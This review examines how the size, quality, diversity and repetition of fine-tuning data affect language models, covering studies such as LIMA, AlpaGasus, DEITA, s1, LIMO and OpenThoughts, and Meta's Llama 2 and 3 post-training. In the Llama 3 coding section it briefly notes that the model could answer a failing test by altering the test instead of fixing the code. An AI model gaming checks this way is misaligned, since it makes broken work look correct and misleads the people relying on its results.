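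Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to bring out knowledge it already has. Their results show that the choice of data matters too. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13B model scored 20% before training and 15% after training on the broad conversations. Training on 6,000 generated questions and answers in the style of the test raised the score to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. The test counts exact matches with short reference answers, so a chatty response can lose marks even if it contains the right fact. Some of both changes may therefore come from format, and the gain does not prove that the model learned new facts.

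In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four model judges to rate responses on five criteria and then give an overall preference. Across the assistants they compared, the style rating had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style drives the overall score, since a judge that favors a response may rate it highly on everything.

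Their second experiment is more convincing because it changed the responses directly. They took one assistant's answers to Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts on which a judge compares each answer with GPT-4's. Adding an important factual error to every answer lowered the score by 13%, and rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The sarcasm was a larger change, since it ran through the whole answer while the error affected one claim. Still, a judge that deducts so little for an important error in every answer is poorly suited to detecting gains in factual accuracy.

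The same researchers combined 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with correct answers, into SOS-Bench (called MisMo-Bench in an earlier workshop version). Models trained on larger SFT datasets tended to score better in all three areas, especially instruction following, but this pattern did not hold on Arena-Hard. They conclude that the amount of SFT data and the diversity of its prompts matter more than how carefully developers curate it.

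The datasets differ in source and content as well as size, which weakens the evidence for an effect of size. Training on the Tülu mixture of 330,000 examples gave better results in all three areas than training on 450,000 machine-generated examples from Magpie. On instruction following, Tülu scored 43.8 and Magpie 36.6. On Arena-Hard, however, Tülu scored 4.3 and Magpie 18.0, so this pair is better evidence of the judge's bias than of the value of size.

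The results on diversity are also mixed. Training on 2.8 million coding examples produced a coding score of only 5.3%, compared with 18.6% for Bagel, a broad set of 4 million examples. In mathematics, training on a specialist set of 860,000 examples produced a score of 13.0%, compared with 10.7% for Bagel, a difference within the margins of error.

Newer judges still have the bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested them on pairs of responses in which only one response used markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type. People chose the formatted response 57% of the time. Four of the five model judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. GPT-4o was also the judge in Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics comparison, so a preference for markdown probably doesn't explain why it favored the LIMA-trained model there, and other features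 of chat style must have mattered more.

### Easy and hard questions within one test

A curve can flatten without any bias in the scoring. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on up to 20,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, with eight or more attempts at each. They started from a model that had already gone through post-training, so their curves show what further demonstrations add. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts, by difficulty:

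| Worked solutions | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 |

Accuracy on the medium problems levels off at about 1,000 examples, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps improving to at least 5,000 and accuracy on the hardest doesn't change. Another model trained from the same starting point on about a million examples reached 64.6% on the hard problems. The plateau on medium problems results partly from how the researchers defined "medium", as problems that models trained on roughly a thousand examples solved more than half the time. The improvement on hard problems doesn't have that flaw, but it was measured on only 12 problems, which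 is a small sample.

The same thing could happen with judged chat scores. If a model can answer most of the prompts well after a thousand demonstrations, the score will stop rising even with a perfect judge. Harder prompts would then show gains that the usual ones don't.

The result also bears on a continuing disagreement about reasoning data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning for reasoning depends less on quantity, since several studies got large improvements from fewer than 1,000 curated examples. Sun and colleagues' figures are consistent with those improvements, since average accuracy over all 30 problems rose from 14.6% to 55.7% with the first 1,000 examples and only to 63.8% with 20,000. But they don't support stopping at 1,000 examples if hard problems matter. Choosing the 1,000 solutions most similar to the hard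 test problems raised accuracy on those problems from 28% to about 33%, while using 2,000 varied solutions raised it to 38.5%.

Both task accuracy and judged chat scores can keep rising with much larger datasets. *OpenThoughts* (2025) built a set of 1.2 million reasoning demonstrations and found that accuracy in mathematics, coding and science kept rising well beyond 31,600 examples, although the curves had dips and jumps. When Li, Du and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on increasing amounts of their Infinity Instruct data, its scores improved on both chat tests and benchmarks, especially in mathematics. The smaller sets contained the responses that a reward model rated highest, so better responses in the larger sets cannot explain the rise. The small model and very broad set of prompts may have left more room for improvement than LIMA's experiment did.

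Demonstrations may not be the best way to get the later gains in reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small amount of SFT that teaches only the form of an answer was enough to prepare a 1-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning, which then improved its reasoning. The study did not test larger models, but it suggests they might need even fewer demonstrations.

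## Quality, diversity and repetition against the number of examples

The claim that quality beats quantity can refer to removing wrong answers, choosing harder or longer examples, covering more kinds of prompts, balancing subjects, or training repeatedly on a few good examples. Researchers usually test these ideas by comparing a small, selected subset of a large pool with the whole pool. This shows which examples in the pool are useful, but it is weaker evidence about how many good examples a model can benefit from.

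### Removing bad answers

Alpaca's 52,000 machine-generated demonstrations include many wrong or irrelevant answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. They trained LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on this subset with Alpaca's training script. On four sets of test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting models to those trained on all 52,000 examples. Three human raters also favoured the 13B version, which won on 63 of 160 prompts, tied on 64 and lost on 33.

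The model trained on the filtered examples also beat one trained on 9,000 random examples, so the gain came from how the examples were chosen, not from using fewer of them. More data still helped within the filtered set. Chen and colleagues trained models on random draws of 3,000 and 6,000 filtered examples, and both did worse than the model trained on all 9,000.

These results are consistent. Adding 43,000 lower-rated examples to 9,000 good ones increases the number of examples but lowers their average quality, and here the loss of quality mattered more. Adding 6,000 good examples to 3,000 good ones changes only the number. Testing whether 9,000 good examples are enough would require comparing them with 52,000 equally good ones, which Alpaca doesn't contain.

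The 7B model also scored higher with the full set on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It scored 40.9% with all the data, 38.8% with the filtered data and 36.9% with 9,000 random examples. On three other benchmarks, it scored less than a point higher with the filtered data than with the full set. Every run made the same number of passes over its data, so training on the full set involved more than five times as many parameter updates, which may explain some of its lead on MMLU.

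### Choosing harder and longer examples

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, selected examples for complexity as well as quality. Their method, DEITA, starts with 2,000 Alpaca examples. ChatGPT rewrites each instruction five times, making it more complex each time, and then scores all six versions side by side, because it gave most examples similar scores when it scored them one at a time. A 7B model learns to predict these scores so that ChatGPT doesn't have to rate the whole pool, and a second model learns to rate response quality in the same way. The researchers then multiply each example's two scores, sort the pool by the result and choose examples from the top down, skipping any that are too similar to one already chosen.

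Liu and colleagues applied DEITA to a pool of 300,000 chat demonstrations. LLaMA 13B scored 6.46 on MT-Bench after training on 6,000 selected examples and 5.84 after training on 6,000 random ones. Mistral-7B scored 7.32 with 10,000 selected examples and 5.89 with 10,000 random ones. Training on 3,000 selected examples matched training on the full pool, and as the selection grew, the score rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues conclude that only a limited share of the pool is really good data. That is reasonable, but the curve does not show the returns to good data alone, because DEITA takes the examples it rates highest first and the average rating falls as the subset grows.

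Selecting examples by a plausible criterion can give worse results than selecting them at random. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a response with high perplexity under the base model could indicate a difficult example. Selecting by perplexity gave an MT-Bench score of 4.06, far below random selection, because most of the selected responses were very short. In a weaker pool of 100,000 examples, selecting the longest responses gave 5.65, almost as good as the trained quality scorer's 5.67 and well above the 4.93 for random selection.

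Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, used this shortcut alone, keeping only the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca. With GPT-4 as judge, Llama-2-7B trained on them won 46.3% of comparisons with the same model trained on LIMA's data and lost 28.3%. People preferred it to the model trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. ChatGPT had scored most of these responses only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have discarded them.

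Model judges tend to favor long answers, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether length alone explained the result. They made the models trained on Alpaca and AlpaGasus data write answers about as long as their own model's, and the judges still preferred their model. LIMA's training responses are also more than twice as long on average as the 1,000 Alpaca responses they used, yet LIMA's data did worse in this comparison. Length is probably a proxy for detail and structure. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the 1,000 responses to improve these, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 3.2% to 6.0%, compared with 2.7% for all 52,000 original examples. With Mistral-7B, however, LIMA's data scored higher on MT-Bench than the longest Alpaca responses (6.18 against 5.80).

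### Covering more kinds of prompts

DEITA removes near-duplicates but doesn't try to cover the whole pool. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) designed a method that does, and applied it to about 2 million demonstrations. They place every example on a two-dimensional map where similar examples lie close together, then estimate each example's "depth", or how much a model can learn from it. They calculate depth by training a base model on a small random sample of the pool, measuring how far the loss on the example's response falls, dividing that drop by the response's length, and multiplying by the number of skills the task requires. To select 10,000 examples, they divide the map into 10,000 cells and take the deepest example from each.

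Qwen models of three sizes improved on AlpacaEval 2.0 as the selected set grew:

| Examples selected | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 6.57 | 11.68 |
| 20,000 | 3.08 | 7.75 | 13.38 |
| 50,000 | 4.35 | 8.02 | 13.77 |

The two larger models gained little after 20,000 examples, and differences of 0.3 or 0.4 could be noise.

Random subsets are a better test of quantity because their average quality stays about the same as they grow. Wu and colleagues confirmed that between 10,000 and 500,000 examples, the depth of their random subsets barely changed while their coverage of the map increased. The scores of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B rose over the whole range on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. DEITA's advantage over random selection shrank as the subsets grew and sometimes became a disadvantage, possibly because its selections covered less of the map.

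On Arena-Hard, though, the full pool sometimes did worse than a smaller subset, which Wu and colleagues attribute to redundant examples. In a separate experiment on mathematics, models trained on 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 randomly selected examples scored 56.4%, 59.1% and 58.6%. With the same numbers of examples chosen by Wu and colleagues, the scores were 62.2%, 63.6% and 64.9%, so 20,000 chosen examples beat 100,000 random ones, and adding more chosen examples still helped.

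### Balancing subjects

Coverage leaves open how much data each subject should get. The data-mixing study by Li and colleagues calculates this by fitting a separate loss curve to each domain i:

L_i = C_i·(N_i + k_i·M_i^(α_i))^(−β_i) + E_i

Here N_i is the number of training tokens from the domain and M_i the number from all other domains. The term with k_i converts those other tokens into an equivalent amount of the domain's own data. To fit the curves for Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers started with 660,000 tokens each of general instructions, mathematics and code. They then trained more models with one domain at a third, half, twice or three times that amount.

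Tripling a domain's data from 660,000 tokens lowers its own loss by 0.032 for general instructions, 0.026 for code and 0.019 for mathematics, according to the fitted values. Each further tripling lowers the loss by less, so at some point it is better to add tokens to another domain. An optimiser finds the mixture with the lowest total loss for a given budget. The researchers compared its mixtures with 21 others, for several models and budgets, and found that its perplexity was on average 0.66% above the best of them.

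The estimate of how much one domain helps another is less reliable. Each fit held the other domains' data constant, so it cannot show how their contribution changes with M_i. Each fit also estimated five unknowns from only five measurements.

Li and colleagues applied the method to the Tülu 3 data, about half of which was mathematics. With the total amount of data fixed, the fitted proportions raised Llama-3.1-70B's average on six tests from 61.1 to 63.8, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 64.4 to 68.0. Giving every domain the same number of tokens produced averages of 63.6 and 67.6, so most of the gain came from correcting the imbalance rather than from the fitted curves. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted proportions raised the average by only 0.3 points, and equal proportions lowered it by a point.

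Rebalancing can also use up a domain's data. The method required more examples of precise instruction following than Tülu 3 contained, so the researchers repeated the existing ones. Llama-3.1-70B's score on IFEval, which tests that skill, fell from 65.3 to 51.2, and they suspect overfitting. But Qwen2.5-32B's score rose from 57.7 to 61.3 under the same method, so the cause is uncertain.

### A thousand reasoning demonstrations or a million

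The dispute over small datasets resumed in early 2025 over demonstrations that include long reasoning. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google Gemini model write its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed examples with technical or formatting faults, leaving 51,581, and kept 384 of these from sources they trusted. From the rest, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve. They then repeatedly drew a subject at random and a question within it, favoring long solutions, until they had 1,000 examples in total.

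Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The table compares the resulting model with other 32B models trained on larger sets. GPQA Diamond is a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 contains 500 competition problems.

| Model | Reasoning demonstrations | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none added | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
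| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

A thousand examples brought most of the gain on MATH500, where a set 800 times as large added less than two points. On AIME, the larger set added almost 23 points. The sets also differ in the source of their solutions. Sky-T1 was trained on solutions from an early version of the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and Bespoke-32B on the same number of examples from DeepSeek-R1. Their AIME scores are 20 points apart.

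Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used even fewer examples in *LIMO*, only 817. They started with tens of millions of problems, removed those that a 7B mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and kept only those that much stronger reasoning models often failed to solve. They then sampled from these across areas of mathematics. After training on the 817 examples, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. Ye and colleagues propose a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis for reasoning: if a model has learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining, a few demonstrations of how to use it are enough.

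Both teams started from a model that had already gone through post-training, so the 817 or 1,000 examples are only the last addition to a much larger total. Muennighoff and colleagues report that training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over their 1,000, while choosing 1,000 by a single criterion, such as length or diversity, lowered AIME accuracy by about 30% on average. This is strong evidence for their selection method. But a Qwen2.5 model could already solve more than half of the questions that passed the formatting checks, so the examples in the full pool were not all as useful as the selected 1,000.

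In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) examined data selection and dataset size together. In most of their more than 1,000 experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 demonstrations. The choice of source made a large difference. Coding questions from the best two sources gave an average score of 41.3 over eight benchmarks, while a mixture of sixteen sources gave 36.4. Choosing questions that a model rated as difficult or answered at length also helped. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though it scored lower on several of the benchmarks itself.

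The team then trained models on 316 to 31,600 examples at each stage of the recipe's development. Scores generally rose with size, and the better recipes raised scores at every size, so additional data still helped when selection improved. With 1.2 million examples, the final recipe gave the 7B model 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025. The team's previous dataset, with 1 million examples, had given 60.7% and 38.7%, so most of the improvement must have come from the recipe rather than the extra 200,000 examples. LIMO's data and a revised version of s1's data both gave lower scores than the OpenThoughts data on the same starting model.

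The 1.2 million examples cover only about 75,000 questions, because the teacher answered each question 16 times. Guha and colleagues had found that several answers to fewer questions worked about as well as single answers to more questions, so they could enlarge the dataset without finding new questions.

The 7B OpenThoughts model beat the 32B s1 model by 19 points on AIME 2024 but scored three points lower on GPQA Diamond, at 53.7%. Perhaps a thousand times more demonstrations can make up for a smaller model in competition mathematics but not in science, where knowledge matters more. This is only a guess, because the two datasets also differ in their teachers and subjects. *Z1* (2025) offers a simpler comparison within one pool of reasoning demonstrations. Training on all 107,000 gave an average score of 53.1, and training on a random 64,000 of them gave 50.1.

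Removing wrong answers worked for Alpaca but seems to matter much less here. Only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's dataset were correct, by its creators' own check. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering answers and found no significant benefit. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one copy of Olmo3-7B, an open base model, on solutions with wrong final answers and another on solutions with right ones. After 16 passes, the first scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, against 37.3% and 23.4% for the second. They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems and still showed useful reasoning; Alpaca's short wrong answers contain much less to learn from.

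### Repeating a small set

Small reasoning datasets usually come with many passes: s1's team made five and LIMO's fifteen. The fixed-budget experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues (February 2026) measured how much this matters, with one demonstration in each of the 51,200 updates. The table gives average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA for three base models:

| Passes | Distinct demonstrations | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
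|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Repetition more than doubled the accuracy of all three models, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate for the single-pass run. Models trained with repetition also lost less general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. As with InstructGPT, their loss on held-out demonstrations rose while their answers improved.

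Much of the gain came from finishing more responses, as repetition seems to teach the model when to stop. A response that never reaches an answer scores zero, however good its reasoning. On GPQA, Olmo3-7B completed 31% of its responses within the length limit after one pass and 99% after 16. Among completed responses, 43% were correct after one pass and 41% after 16. The single-pass model may have completed its responses on easier questions, though, so its reasoning may also have been somewhat worse.

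This result depends on the fixed number of updates. The study does not show that 3,200 demonstrations are better than 51,200 when a developer makes 16 passes over either. In a related experiment on mathematics, Kopiczko and colleagues kept the passes at 16 and increased the demonstrations from 400 to 1,600, which also quadrupled the updates. More examples were still useful if they came from a good teacher. Accuracy rose from 26.1% to 35.5% when an 8B model had written the solutions, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% when a 0.6B model had.

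The researchers say they cannot explain why memorising the training data should improve performance on new problems. The best dataset size varies with the model and the data, and they have no reliable way to choose it in advance. They advise against adding more passes over the data once the model predicts nearly every token of its training responses correctly. Qwen3-4B reached that point earlier than the larger models, and further passes lowered its accuracy.

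## Meta's Llama reports: from demonstrations to preferences

The experiments so far varied demonstrations and used no preference pairs. A developer who also pays people to compare responses has to decide how to divide the budget between the two kinds of data. Meta described such a decision in July 2023, two months after LIMA. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preference pairs for its assistant, Llama 2-Chat, or about 51 pairs per demonstration.

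### Why Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations

The Llama 2 team began SFT with public instruction data, but judged that much of the available third-party data lacked quality and diversity, especially for dialogue. They set aside millions of these examples and had vendors' annotators write new prompts and answers, which notably improved their results. They considered this finding similar in spirit to LIMA's, although their final set was 27 times as large. They also noticed that model performance differed markedly depending on which vendor supplied the data, so the value of a given number of handwritten demonstrations can depend on who writes them.

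The team checked 180 examples by hand, comparing the annotators' answers with responses from the SFT model, and found that the model's were often as good. If a model already writes about as well as the annotators, training it on more of their answers will usually improve it little, so the team moved most of the annotation effort to preference comparisons.

That was a sensible reason to stop, but it isn't evidence of a plateau. Touvron and colleagues published no scores for models trained on, say, 5,000, 10,000 and 27,540 demonstrations. A sample of 180 also provides little evidence about rare or difficult tasks, where an expert's answer might still have been much better than the model's. The result also depends on the annotators. The team points out that a model learns from annotators' bad answers as well as their good ones, and that the skill of the best writers limits what it can learn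 by imitation.

Comparisons depend less on annotators' writing skill, because people can often recognize a better answer than they could write. Meta's team also suggests that annotators are more consistent as judges than as writers. Many of its members had favored demonstrations for their denser signal, since a demonstration provides a target for every token, while a comparison provides one judgment on two whole responses. They came to consider reinforcement learning highly effective, particularly for its cost. However, they never compared models trained on equal budgets of each kind of data, so the report doesn't show how many demonstrations a comparison is worth.

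A small number of demonstrations could still teach a specific behavior. The team wrote 1,000 examples with questions about dates, such as how long ago Barack Obama became president, and labeled each with the date the question was asked. In dozens of manual tests, the model adjusted its answers to the date it was given. The team didn't try other amounts, so fewer examples may have been enough.

### Fourteen weeks of comparisons

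For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta asked for one choice between two responses, instead of a longer ranking as for InstructGPT, to get more varied prompts. The pairs may still overlap somewhat, because the average conversation had 3.9 turns and two comparisons from the same conversation would share much of their text.

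The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew as Meta added annotators and the annotators became faster:

| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 259 |

The first seven batches contained a fifth of the data, and the last three contained 45%. Meta also had about 1.5 million public comparisons, most of them from Stack Exchange. It used these to train early reward models while it waited for its own data, and kept some in the mixture because it saw no harm from them. Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately and trained a reward model for each. It trained the reward models for one pass over the data because more passes led to overfitting.

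As the data accumulated, the team used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train five successive versions of the assistant, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4 they used only rejection sampling, then they added proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated responses for rejection sampling, and the smaller models trained on its best ones. V3 learned only from V2's responses and became worse at writing rhymes. The team then included the best responses from all earlier versions, which they say fixed the problem.

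### Why each version needed new comparisons

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training pairs. Suppose an early assistant often ignores half of a question. Annotators will prefer the responses that address all of it, and the reward model will learn to score those responses higher. Once a later assistant answers the whole question every time, its responses differ in subtler ways, and the old pairs contain little information about these differences. The reward model's scores are then a poor guide for further training. To prevent this, Touvron and colleagues collected new comparisons of responses from the latest version before training the next one.

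Meta did not report how much a reward model's accuracy falls without new data. Its tests of the Open Assistant project's reward model give a rough idea of how badly such a model can do on unfamiliar responses. That model agreed with people on 67.7% of a public set of helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic, but on only 53.8% of Meta's, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the drop must come from Meta's comparisons being harder, because Meta's own helpfulness model also did worse on them, at 63.2% against 72.0% on Anthropic's.

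Collecting new pairs also became less productive as the assistant improved, because annotators have trouble choosing between two good responses. The share of near-ties rose sharply over the 14 batches, while the share of pairs with a "significantly better" response fell. This happened even though Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move to more complex ones.

The reward models also had trouble with near-ties. The table shows how often each model agreed with the annotators on pairs it had not seen in training:

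| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Annotators also agree with one another less when responses are similar, so many labels for near-ties could easily have gone the other way, and no model could predict them reliably. The reward models' low accuracy on these pairs is therefore not necessarily a weakness in the models. The team considers accuracy on clearly different responses the most important for improving the assistant.

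Average accuracy therefore depends heavily on the mix of pairs in the test set. If the pairs were split equally among the four ratings, the helpfulness model would score 66.0%. If 40% were near-ties, 30% "slightly better", 20% "better" and 10% "significantly better", the same model would score 61.7%. A developer who tests each new reward model on that week's comparisons could see accuracy fall even though the new model is as good as the previous one or better.

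### Reward-model curves that had not flattened

Each week, the Llama 2 team trained reward models of several sizes on the comparisons collected so far. Larger models were more accurate with a similar amount of data. Accuracy was still rising when the models were trained on all the data collected, and the team concluded that more annotation would improve it further.

This is the report's best evidence on returns to preference data, and it covers a far wider range than the studies of handwritten demonstrations. But the curve combines the effect of more pairs with the effect of newer ones. The test set contained 1,000 comparisons from each batch, so adding a new batch to the training data also added examples that closely resembled part of the test. This similarity could explain some of the late improvement. Training on random subsets of all 1.4 million pairs would have isolated the effect of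 quantity.

The curves also measure the reward model, not the assistant. Touvron and colleagues argue that, all else being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better assistant. They found that their reward models' scores rose with people's ratings of response quality, which supports using the scores to compare responses. But they did not test their argument by training otherwise identical assistants with reward models built from different amounts of data.

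Llama 2-Chat improved over successive versions. According to Meta's own reward models, it overtook ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after V3. GPT-4, a more neutral judge, gave the final version a smaller lead, with a win rate above 60% excluding ties. The lead was smaller still among human raters, who compared responses to about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. They preferred the 70B model's response 36% of the time, called it a tie 31.5% of the time, and preferred ChatGPT's in the rest. None of these prompts involved coding or reasoning. The progress from V1 to V5 doesn't show how performance scales with the number of comparisons, because the training prompts and methods changed along with the amount of data.

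### The margin term

The strength ratings gave the Llama 2 team information that an ordinary preference label leaves out. They used it by adding a margin m to the reward-model loss:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

In one version, m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near-tie. A second version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With a margin of 1, a pair whose preferred response scores 1 point higher has a loss of 0.69, the same as a pair with equal scores and no margin. Training therefore pushes the scores of clearly different responses further apart.

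The benefit was small. The smaller margins raised the helpfulness model's average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%, and the larger ones raised it to 62.9%. On the clearest pairs, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the smaller margins and to 80.7% with the larger ones. Accuracy on near-ties fell from 54.5% to 54.3% with the larger margins.

A year later, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the improvement from the margin had diminished as the data grew, but gives no figures. A likely reason is that a large dataset already contains much of the information the margin provided. If annotators almost always prefer one kind of response to another, the ordinary loss pushes the scores far apart, and if they are divided, it keeps the scores close. With enough comparisons, a reward model can learn how strong a preference is from how consistent the labels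 are.

### Llama 3's six rounds

The Llama 3 report describes assistants with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which Meta released in July 2024 as Llama 3.1. Meta post-trained them in six rounds. In each round, it collected new comparisons, trained a reward model, used it to select responses for SFT, and finished with DPO. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and gave better results, especially at following precise instructions.

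Annotators again chose between responses from two models and rated the strength of their preference. The team kept only pairs in which the chosen response was "significantly better" or "better". Annotators could also improve the chosen response by editing it or asking the model to revise it. The improved version ranked above both original responses, so one prompt could supply three preference pairs.

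The reward model was trained on all the retained comparisons from every round, while DPO used mainly the latest batches. The team says it favoured recent pairs for DPO because they better match what the model being trained produces. A pair from a much weaker model could also do harm in DPO, because even the chosen response may be worse than what the current assistant would write. A reward model only has to judge responses, so older pairs can still help it recognise bad ones.

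For rejection sampling, the team generated between 10 and 30 responses to each of the annotators' prompts. More samples help, but with diminishing returns. If the scores for a prompt followed a normal distribution, the best of 10 responses would on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 would be 2.0 above it. Tripling the computation would raise the expected gain by only a third. The team saw no gains from rejection sampling on their tests of tool use, and relied on people's comparisons and edits for tool use instead.

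Models generated most of the resulting SFT data. In the multilingual part, for which the team gives a breakdown, linguists and native speakers supplied only 2.4% of the examples. That figure understates the human work involved, because another 18.8% came from rejection sampling, which used human prompts and a reward model trained on human comparisons.

The mix of subjects differed between the two kinds of data:

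| Subject | Share of comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Coding | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions | not listed | 8.1% |
| Long documents | not listed | 0.11% |

Long documents show how misleading a count of examples can be. SFT on short examples alone seriously damaged the model's ability to handle long texts. Meta found that mixing in 0.1% machine-generated long examples gave the best balance between short and long tasks. These examples averaged about 38,000 tokens, compared with 846 for the whole set, so they made up roughly 5% of the tokens.

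### When machine-made code helped

The Llama 3 team generated over 2.7 million coding examples for SFT. The 8B and 70B models improved significantly when they trained on code written by a larger model. The 405B model had no larger Llama to learn from, and training it on its own code did not help and sometimes made the model worse. A model's unchecked answers contain its usual mistakes, with no indication of which answers are wrong, so training on more of them does not correct those mistakes.

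The team therefore added a source of information from outside the model. They gave Llama 3 random pieces of existing code, had it write a wide range of programming problems inspired by them, and then had it write solutions. Software checked each solution for syntax and style errors, and the model wrote tests that the solution had to pass when it ran. If a solution failed, the model received the error message and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. The training data included only the dialogues that passed every check, which numbered about a million.

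The checks were not fully independent, because the model could respond to a failed test by changing the test instead of the code. The team also published no benchmark scores comparing the 405B model with and without this data, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Their account still suggests that the returns to machine-made data depend on what the model can learn from it, and that this information may come from a stronger teacher or from running the code.

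About 1.2 million further examples covered tasks such as explaining and documenting code, where running the program is a less informative test of quality. Llama 3 described an existing piece of code, then reconstructed the code from the description alone. It compared the result with the original, and the team kept the examples Llama 3 rated most faithful.

Strict filtering of coding data at first lowered benchmark scores. The team used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade coding responses from rejection sampling on correctness and style, and kept only those that passed on both. Scores fell mainly because this removed too many of the difficult prompts. To bring difficult prompts back into the data, the team revised responses to the hardest ones until they passed.

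### What Meta has disclosed about the amount of data

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the procedure in detail but gives only percentages, not totals, for comparisons and SFT examples. It also doesn't give the share of comparisons that the team discarded as near-ties. The model cards, short documents that accompany the downloads, add two incomplete figures. For the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, Meta reported over 10 million human-annotated examples, about seven times as many as Llama 2's demonstrations and comparisons combined. The card doesn't separate demonstrations from comparisons or define an example. In July, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* card listed over 25 million synthetic examples but gave no number for human ones.

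Even with complete totals, we could not tell how much the extra comparisons contributed to Llama 3's improvement, because Meta made other changes that could each account for much of it. Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model with almost 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model, replaced PPO with DPO, and used models to generate most of the SFT data.

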